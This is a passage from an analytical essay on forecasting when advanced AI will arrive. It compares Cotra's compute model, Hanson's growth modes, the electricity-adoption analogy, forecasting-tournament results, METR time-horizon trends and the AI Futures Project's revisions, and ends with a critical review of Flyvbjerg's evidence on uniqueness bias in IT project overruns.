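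years = log(computation required / computation available) / log(yearly growth factor)

GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. If training advanced AI required 10³⁵, a trillion times more, and effective compute grew 2.6-fold a year, reaching that level would take 29 years, until 2049. Both figures are illustrative, but Cotra's full calculation gave a similar date. Epoch AI summarises it as an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Epoch AI's staff found Cotra's model the most convincing of the five they reviewed and gave it half the weight, compared with 16% for the forecast based on Hanson's modes.

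### Had the brain comparison already failed?

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that people had tried for decades to forecast AI by comparing computers with the brain, without success. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, projected when a supercomputer would match it, and expected human-level AI by about 2010. Hanson's paper records that a decade later Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a desktop computer to match the brain in roughly the mid-2020s, and thought that computers might then replace most human labour.

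Yudkowsky also argues that we should expect these forecasts to fail because engineers are not copying the brain's algorithms. A machine may therefore need far more computation than a brain or far less, and we can't tell which from the brain's total. Similarly, nobody could have worked out an aeroplane's fuel consumption from how much a pigeon eats.

Cotra's defenders can reply that she allowed for this. Moravec compared the computing power needed to run a mind, whereas she estimated the computing power needed to train one and spread her uncertainty over 28 orders of magnitude. Her assumption that progress would come largely from computation has also held up well. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits her with anticipating the boom in data centres and finds that most of the improvement since 2020 came from more computing power.

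Yudkowsky seems right that we can learn little from the brain about exactly how much compute advanced AI will need. But the faster effective compute grows, the less this matters. A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by about seven years if effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year, but by only three if it grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate later data show. Cotra's forecast was most clearly wrong about the growth rate.

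### Why the date was too late

In 2023 Davidson published a version of Cotra's model that allows AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median from about 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the inputs with data Epoch AI had since collected, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* applies his findings to Cotra's original forecast.

Cotra had been close on companies' willingness to spend and on the falling price of computation. But developers had also been lengthening training runs, which she left out, so the computation used in the largest runs grew faster than spending and prices alone implied. Her biggest error was expecting better algorithms to make training only about 30% more efficient each year, when the later estimate was 200%, a threefold improvement. The computation used in the largest runs was growing 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute, which also counts gains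 from algorithms, was growing about 10.7-fold.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, which implies that algorithms improved roughly 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise directly for something nobody had built and might have to solve several separate problems at once.

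The adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019 the image-recognition score was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the simple savings there, while many more remained to be found at the frontier.

The table shows how much this one input changes the year in which effective compute would reach the illustrative 10³⁵ operations, starting from 10²³ in 2020.

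| Yearly improvement in algorithms | If computation in the largest runs doubles each year | If it grows 3.6-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 2049 | 2038 |
| 1.7-fold (image recognition) | 2043 | 2035 |
| 3-fold (later estimate) | 2035 | 2032 |

Even if Cotra had used the image-recognition figure unchanged, she would have closed only about a third of the gap between her growth rate for algorithms and the later estimate. The dates on the right are also too early if growth slows, which it must at some point because 3.6-fold growth would soon require more money than any company has.

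Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts based on computing power centred on the 2030s. The reviews establish that one of the inputs was much too low, and that correcting it moves the 2052 date earlier by a decade or more. Nobody can yet prove that 2052 was too late, because AGI has not arrived.

### Electricity and the speed of adoption

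In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

The history of electricity shows why such a technology can take decades to change an economy. In late nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine drove every machine through long shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. This required new factories, new habits and managers who understood the possibilities, and it took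 until the 1920s.

Electric motors already worked throughout the forty years between the first power stations and the surge in productivity, so we can't infer from that delay how long inventors needed to produce a good motor. Sarma and colleagues likewise distinguish AI's technical capability from its deployment, and its deployment from the transformation of society. The 2062 forecast, which counts from ChatGPT's release, is therefore at best a date for the economic effects of AI like ChatGPT. If someone builds AGI in 2035, the comparison suggests that productivity will surge around 2075, but it is equally consistent with AGI arriving in 2028 or 2090.

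Narayanan and Kapoor's current position fits this reading. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. They give no date for AGI.

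Their doubts about AI's capabilities come from tests, not from the history of electricity. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the trials as models improve, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

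The main objection to the electricity analogy is that a sufficiently capable AI might redesign the factory around itself, which a motor could not do. Kapoor and colleagues associate this view with the heads of AI companies who expect a century of progress within a few years. Hanson's argument about labour partly supports it. If most of the delay comes from the time people need to learn, plan and reorganise, machines that can do those jobs should shorten the delay.

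Kapoor and colleagues reply with the example of medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug must then go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They don't think such delays are permanent, and want researchers to study whether computer simulations or better regulation could shorten the trials. The reply is convincing for medicine, where even a brilliant scientist has to wait to see whether patients recover. It is weaker for AI research, because a company that builds AI can use its own systems the same day, without asking a regulator or rebuilding a factory. The bottlenecks could therefore delay the effects of AGI by decades without much delaying its development.

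### What each analogy holds fixed

Hanson assumes that the next growth mode will resemble earlier ones in how much it speeds up growth and in how many doublings precede it. This spares him from having to explain why the earlier transitions happened, but it also means that he can't check whether the same causes still operate.

Cotra holds fixed the amount of computation that 2020's methods would need to train transformative AI, and lets prices, spending and algorithms change. This made her forecast easier to correct than Hanson's pattern, which has no separate parts. Crox could replace a bad growth rate with a better one and leave the rest of her forecast alone.

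Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people and institutions will change how they work at the same pace as in the past. There is a great deal of evidence about that pace from many technologies, but all of it comes from periods when people had to make the changes themselves.

AI that does human work could undermine each of these assumptions. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months, and then programs running on those chips take over the engineers' work. The next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4½, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe this literally, because of physical limits, but he thinks it would be just as odd to assume that progress would continue at exactly the old pace. Davidson's 2023 update applies a milder version of the same reasoning to Cotra's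 model.

Hanson's 2075 is for a jump in economic growth, Cotra's 2052 is for the first affordable training run, and the electricity analogy's 2062 is for a rise in productivity. Because these are different events, the dates only appear to roughly agree, and it would be a mistake to combine them in a similarity-weighted average like the one for fission and aviation. It makes more sense to put the events in order. If transformative AI first becomes affordable in 2052 and adoption takes as long as it did for electricity, productivity will surge around 2092. If better algorithms bring the training run forward to 2035, the surge moves to 2075.

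## Have outside-view forecasts of AI been accurate?

Nobody can yet check dates like Hanson's 2075 or Cotra's 2052, but many shorter-term AI forecasts now have known outcomes, such as forecasts of how well the best model would do on a particular test by a particular year. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters with excellent records expected far too little progress. Since then, people who extended the trend in test scores have often come closer, although figures from inside the AI companies suggest that the tests overstate how much real work AI can do.

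### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The other 89 were experts on AI or on other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked in teams over four months, revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

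The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. The figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
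| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models were behind all four results, so anyone who underestimated those models was likely to miss every time. This makes the results closer to one big surprise than to four. If they had been unrelated, we could have multiplied the probabilities, and the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

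The same people made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the participants were not sceptical of new technology in general. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

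Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate and may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute points out that many of the questions suited these algorithms because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores are neither, so the overall result doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted them.

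### Did base rates cause the errors?

Base rates were clearly useful for other questions in the tournament, so the outside view itself may not be to blame for the AI errors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that centuries of records on natural plagues give a base rate of about 25% per century, which forecasters could then adjust for better medicine. The AI questions had no comparable record, and the most obvious substitute, the record of past predictions about AI, encourages scepticism.

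Hadshar (2023) collected the teams' written reasons in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and these give this explanation some support. One team wrote that its members mainly disagreed about whether to project from recent models or take "the long view", which emphasised some 75 years of over-optimistic predictions. Another thought that forecasts by AI experts and enthusiasts deserved less weight because of their record of extreme optimism.

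But the teams also gave many inside-view reasons for expecting a long wait. Several thought that deep learning would need another breakthrough. Others argued that most human behaviour is not recorded in any database that AI could train on, or that a single system would struggle to meet several demanding criteria at once. Some used base rates to argue for early dates, since AI researchers had often set themselves seemingly impossible tasks and completed them within a decade or two.

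These passages are about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, so they don't explain the forecasts for MATH or the Olympiad, which a team could have got wrong for other reasons. The rationales show that participants used reference classes, but not that the reference classes caused the errors in the table.

People who relied on other methods underestimated AI too. Cotra's detailed model erred toward late dates because she expected algorithms to improve more slowly than they did. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and experts did even worse. But experts did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, so it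 isn't clear how much knowledge of the field helps.

Forecasters again underestimated AI progress in 2026. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) reports that superforecasters had expected AI to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability only by the end of the year. Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached that level in May.

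If base rates did contribute to the errors, the choice of reference class probably mattered more than the decision to use one. A forecaster in 2022 could have asked how quickly AI systems usually master a new test, instead of how often predictions about AI come true. Both are outside views, but the first would probably have given better forecasts of test scores.

### Extrapolating from trends

Trend extrapolation is another way to forecast from the past. It relies on the history of a single quantity, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide which other cases are similar. But someone must have measured that quantity for long enough to establish a trend.

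Recent short-term forecasts of AI test scores have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people predicted that year's progress. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were much more optimistic than the tournament's participants. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. They did worst on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where they expected 62% and the best system scored 82%. Some who gave low forecasts had said that the test looked hard but had not extrapolated from earlier scores, and others had expected companies to avoid publishing alarming results.

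Extrapolation did not always help. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

For AI timelines, the most influential trend is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in March 2025. METR times skilled programmers on software tasks, which range from looking up a fact to many hours of work, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer:

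log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α reflects the system's ability and β is how sharply p falls as t rises. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 4 minutes, however long GPT-4 itself takes.

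METR at first found that the horizon doubled every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a more recent estimate of 129 days, and a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. To extrapolate, a forecaster picks a target and calculates

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times Mythos's horizon, so reaching it would take about seven doublings. Counting from May 2026, AI would get there in late 2028 at the recent pace and in mid-2030 at the original one. If AGI required a horizon of ten working years, the first date would be 14 months later and the second 23 months later. So if the trend continues and some horizon does amount to AGI, a large disagreement about the required horizon changes the date only modestly.

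The measurements are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that errors in the human completion times may make the best models' horizons about 30% too high, although the error could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A 30% correction would delay the dates by only about two months at the recent pace of progress.

Nguyen and Fithian's finding may matter more for long extrapolations. They estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's data. But extrapolating that growth means assuming that each doubling will keep taking the same time, and nobody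 knows whether going from a week to a year will be easy or hard.

### A curve that levelled off too early

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that the exponential growth in horizons might already be slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Such a curve grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then levels off at twice the height it had at that point. Their best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which implied that the horizon would never rise much above double its mid-2025 level.

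The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out the same month and broke away from the curve. Its horizon was about 12 hours, while METR had first put its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at just under five. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the curve first in a "hall of fame" of forecasts that had trends flattening too soon. Official projections of solar power, which kept predicting that growth was about to level off, rank second. These examples are all failures, so they don't show how often such predictions succeed. The post also mentions one trend that did flatten, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since engineers reached the limits of the last type of engine anyone thought worth developing.

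Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised errors in the horizon itself, so the last few models, with by far the longest horizons, had the most influence. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models more weight. Ge and colleagues also judged each curve on the same data they used to fit it. They acknowledged this and said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

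Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting several curves to part of the data and checking how well each predicted the rest. Three of the four measures of AI ability showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which has been tested less. It treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the basic language model and one from reasoning, each with its own S-shaped curve. In this model, growth from reasoning starts to slow in June 2026. Its forecasts are similar to METR's until about July, but METR's series ended in May with Claude Mythos. By then METR's tasks were too short to measure the best systems properly. Even after METR doubled the number of long tasks, as it reports in *Time Horizon 1.1*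 (2026), only 31 took eight hours or more. The series therefore can't show whether progress slowed in the second half of the year.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend should assume it will last about as long again as it already has. The same crude rule gave 2096 when applied to the search for AGI. AI's rapid growth dates from about 2019, so by this rule it would last another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two. Seven years at METR's original pace would bring twelve more doublings, enough to take a 16-hour time horizon to about 33 working years by 2033. The forecaster still has to choose which history to apply the rule to, and that choice changes the forecast by decades.

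### How well AI does on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported how often AI agents succeeded each month at tasks of different lengths in the company's own research. In November the company published a more detailed update with a revised method and a longer series.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such figures that the benchmark trends are badly misleading. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after correcting for ambiguous or impossible assignments, and agents at Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolations of METR's trend predict a task length 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

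The gap is clearly real, but its size depends on the comparison. METR's series had ended, so the 33-fold figure relies on horizons for newer models inferred from their scores on other tests. METR's last measurement at 80% reliability, for Claude Mythos, was three to four hours, which is 12 to 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Some of this difference probably arises because METR times generally skilled programmers. Naam acknowledges that a specialist might do the same task up to ten times as fast.

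Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers also assigned agents more complex and longer-running work as the year went on, which could hide some of the improvement. Success rates still generally rose in several categories of difficulty, but agents still rarely did high-level planning.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not delay the predicted dates by much. If real tasks must be 12 times shorter than benchmark tasks for AI to succeed equally often, its ability at real work is about three and a half doublings behind, or 15 months at the recent pace. But if the gap is growing, as Naam believes, ability at real work is improving more slowly than benchmark performance, and forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks will be less accurate the further ahead they go. A few months of data from one company are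 not enough to tell whether the gap is growing.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has repeatedly revised its forecast dates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then its own development during 2027. The group's forecasts use several milestones, including two that could arrive before AGI. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, the equivalent for a company's whole research staff.

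| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates coding | 2027 as the most likely year |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (all authors) |

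The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* covered the December revision, which also moved the forecast for superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo said things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario had described for its first year. He added that the group's own dates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a January correction in which the group said it had never been confident of AGI in 2027.

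Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved its dates earlier again. In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates little but admitted that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". The group didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers.

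The big change in November followed a report by METR. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in previous years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

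On that measure, AI progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. On Naam's measure, the scenario's estimate of the length of real tasks that AI could do was more than a hundred times too high. Both could be roughly right, because AI might speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks.

In November, the project used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement pointed to one by the end of 2027, and extrapolating the speed-up that staff reported pointed to mid-2028. The project's main model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate, pointed to February 2027. None of these methods uses a reference class. Several of them depend on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

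Outsiders can't check most of those data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it could help competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

Forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier, so the reversals are not a fault in themselves. But a forecast that moves by years in both directions within twelve months depends heavily on the latest evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people should have changed their forecasts sooner. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before METR's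 report.

### The range of forecasts in late 2026

Some of the earliest dates came from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a round-up of revised forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

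Others expected a longer wait. Epoch AI notes that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has publicly argued that advanced AI is several decades away. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047, but this was 13 years earlier than the median in the previous survey, according to Sarma and colleagues.

The forecasts that put advanced AI furthest in the future are also among the oldest. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", and its AI experts gave 2046. To count, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test and meet three other criteria. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. That was not very consistent with the roughly 21% chance superforecasters had given that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed.

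Accuracy on the questions resolved so far doesn't favour either side's AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Someone can correctly predict rapid progress on tests and still expect AGI to be decades away, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

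The AI Futures Project's forecast for the end of 2027 will be one of the first to come due, but it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause in development would make it hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, and another gives 5%. If such AI arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by ten to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 95 to 50, which is less than two to one. Its arrival would therefore be strong evidence against people who expect a long wait for AGI, but its absence would be only weak evidence against people who expect AGI soon.

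## What is uniqueness bias, and how strong is the evidence for it?

The AI Futures Project based its most recent forecast dates on recent data from inside AI companies, not on how long earlier technologies took. Forecasters can have good reasons for setting past cases aside, but Bent Flyvbjerg thinks project managers often do so because they wrongly believe nobody has attempted anything like their project before. He calls this tendency to see one's own project as more unusual than it is "uniqueness bias". The main evidence for it concerns the costs of IT projects, not their schedules.

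### From people to projects

Psychologists first used the term "uniqueness bias" in the 1980s for people's tendency to think they are more unusual than they are, for example unusually healthy or clever. They can detect this bias in a group without examining anyone, because if most members say they are healthier than the group's median member, some must be wrong. No similar arithmetic works for projects, so anyone who suspects a manager of exaggerating a project's novelty has to look for precedents.

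Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, applied the term to planners and managers. He argued that large projects often use non-standard technology and designs, so the people running them see them as unique and learn less from other projects. Engineers also enjoy building the first of anything. The Project Management Institute, the largest professional body in project management, encourages the belief too by defining a project as a temporary effort to create something "unique". Its British equivalent had a similar definition but has dropped the word.

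The proposed mechanism is that a manager who thinks a project has no precedent has no reason to look for one, so the plan leaves out risks that other teams have already discovered. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that such managers may also bypass the usual estimating, procurement and audit procedures, which would let problems build up unnoticed, but they have not tested this.

They think the belief usually comes from mistaking what is new locally for what is new everywhere. California has never built a high-speed railway, but other places have built dozens. At a global logistics company, one manager rated a Czech project as absolutely unique, though it was the installation of a standard warehouse software package that the company already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites. The manager explained that nobody had used the software in the Czech Republic before and that no local developers knew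 it. This was a real difficulty, but colleagues abroad could solve it, and the chief information officer told the manager to fly to headquarters and talk to them.

### Honest mistakes and sales pitches

Some people claim their project is new without believing it, because funders like new things. For example, former employees of the dating app Tinder created a rival, Bumble, and did not advertise it as a copy. Flyvbjerg and colleagues count such deliberate claims as a strategic form of uniqueness bias, alongside the honest form.

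Flyvbjerg and Kahneman had a similar disagreement about cost overruns in 2003. Kahneman blamed sincere optimism, while Flyvbjerg blamed forecasters who "cook" their figures to get projects started. Flyvbjerg (2021) reports in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* that they eventually agreed that both happen and that deception matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise.

The difference matters because a list of precedents can correct an honest mistake but not deliberate exaggeration. A manager who exaggerates a project's novelty to win funding may already know the precedents.

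### The study of 219 IT projects

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the idea in the 2024 working paper that also describes Sweden's estimate for dismantling its reactors. They contacted 365 organisations, of which 34 had suitable records and agreed to share them. They then interviewed the leaders of 219 projects completed between 2005 and 2014, which cost between $77,000 and $4.5 billion. The leaders rated how far they agreed that their project was unique and so hard to compare with others, on a scale from 1 (not unique at all) to 10 (truly one of a kind).

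The researchers compared these ratings with how far each project departed from the estimates made at the final investment decision. Not every project had data for every outcome.

| Outcome | Projects | Relationship with perceived uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun | 167 | About 5 percentage points more per point on the scale (95% interval 1.1 to 8.7) |
| Extreme cost overrun (76% or more) | 167 | Modelled risk rises from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 37% at the top |
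| Schedule overrun | 108 | None found (Kendall's tau 0.05, p = 0.52) |
| Benefits compared with forecast | 38 | None found (Kendall's tau 0.11, p = 0.42) |

On the fitted line for cost, a project rated 1 finished about 6% under budget and a project rated 10 about 38% over. That gap of about 44 percentage points is very uncertain, as the interval runs from 10 to 78. The result does not seem to come from large projects both feeling unusual and going wrong more often, because the ratings had no significant relationship with cost or duration, whether estimated or actual.

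The 37% figure is uncertain because it comes from a curve fitted to all 167 projects, of which only about 27 had an extreme overrun and few scored 9 or 10. The coefficients printed in the working paper give about 30% at the top of the scale instead, and rounding does not explain the difference.

The schedule result matters most for forecasting dates. Kendall's tau measures how often two rankings agree. A value of 0.05 means that in a pair of projects, the one that seemed more unique had the larger delay only slightly more than half the time. With 108 projects, a rough 95% interval for tau is −0.10 to 0.20, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. But it gives no reason to think that people who consider their project unique are worse at predicting when it will finish. The working paper's statistical evidence for the bias is about money, although it uses the late delivery of Kahneman's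 textbook as an illustration.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues later overstated their findings in *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), an article for Harvard Business Review. They write that belief in uniqueness leads to "significant cost and schedule overruns", and they present the modelled 37% as the share of top-rated projects that actually had an extreme overrun.

### Did the belief cause the overruns?

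The leaders gave their ratings after their projects had ended, when they knew how things had gone. Someone whose project went far over budget may decide afterward that it was unusual. The overrun would then have caused the belief, rather than the other way round.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that their statistics cannot rule this out, but they offer two replies. The first is that the ratings also correlated with features such as complex processing, shifting requirements and unknowns in the design, which suggests that the leaders were describing more than the outcome. This is the weaker reply, because the information about unknowns and requirements came from the same interviews, and hindsight could easily have influenced those answers too. The second cites psychological experiments in which people who wrongly thought themselves unusual misjudged their own risks, which makes the proposed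 direction plausible.

The schedule result supports the paper's claim in one way. If leaders were calling troubled projects unique just to excuse them, we would expect late projects to get higher uniqueness ratings too. But the result also counts against the proposed mechanism, because a manager who ignores other projects should misjudge both the time and the cost of the work.

Another possibility is that difficulty makes projects both seem unusual and cost more than planned. The authors respond that once they controlled for the uniqueness rating, none of the features that correlated with it helped predict extreme overruns. However, a larger model in their appendix links unknowns in the design to extreme overruns (p = 0.039). They removed this variable from the final model because the link was not strong enough. In the final model, disagreement among stakeholders is a slightly better predictor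 than perceived uniqueness, and the whole model explains only 14% of the variation.

Uniqueness was also one of 36 characteristics that the team asked about. If none of the 36 had any real connection with cost, and all were independent, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one result as strong as the main finding on average overruns (p = 0.012). The chance of at least one result as strong as the finding on extreme overruns (p = 0.001) would be under 4%, so that finding is harder to dismiss as luck.

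The group had reported the pattern before. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) calls a belief in uniqueness one of the most reliable predictors of unusually large overruns in big IT projects. Alexander Budzier, who collected the data for the 2024 study, drew on 4,307 projects for his 2014 doctoral thesis, *Theorizing outliers*, and found that perceived uniqueness was one of five variables associated with extreme outcomes. The dates and authors suggest that the data overlap, so these findings are probably weaker confirmation than results from different projects would be. A better test would be to collect managers' ratings before work begins and later compare them with the results. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend something similar.

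### Who was left out?

The study included only completed projects, so it can't show whether managers who think their project is unique are more likely to abandon it. If they are, the study leaves out some of the worst outcomes. Organisations that keep good records and share them are probably also better managed than most, as the authors point out.

It is also unclear whether the result applies outside IT. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that its cost risk was unlike that of any other type. A relationship measured in IT may therefore be weaker, or absent, in railways or scientific research.

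Other researchers doubt that bias of any kind is the main cause of overruns. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues review the dispute in *Reference class forecasting* (2025) and conclude that the science is "far from settled". Critics such as Peter Love blame complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error. They point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that the many people working on a large estimate may correct one another's biases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer the last point well with an experiment in which groups predicted even earlier completion times than individuals did.

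### Were the projects really not unique?

A belief in uniqueness is a bias only if it is false. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore compared the scope and start dates of the 59 projects rated 7 or more with those of 6,219 others. They found a similar project in the same organisation or industry for each of the 59. Five, for instance, were banks' projects to comply with new regulations, and each bank had done similar work before.

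This is reasonable evidence that the managers had something to learn from others, but it is a loose test of whether they were wrong. The researchers judged similarity themselves and published no rule for how close a match had to be. They also accepted projects under way at the same time, such as other banks' work on the same regulation. The managers may be able to get advice from the people on those projects, but the final costs aren't known yet.

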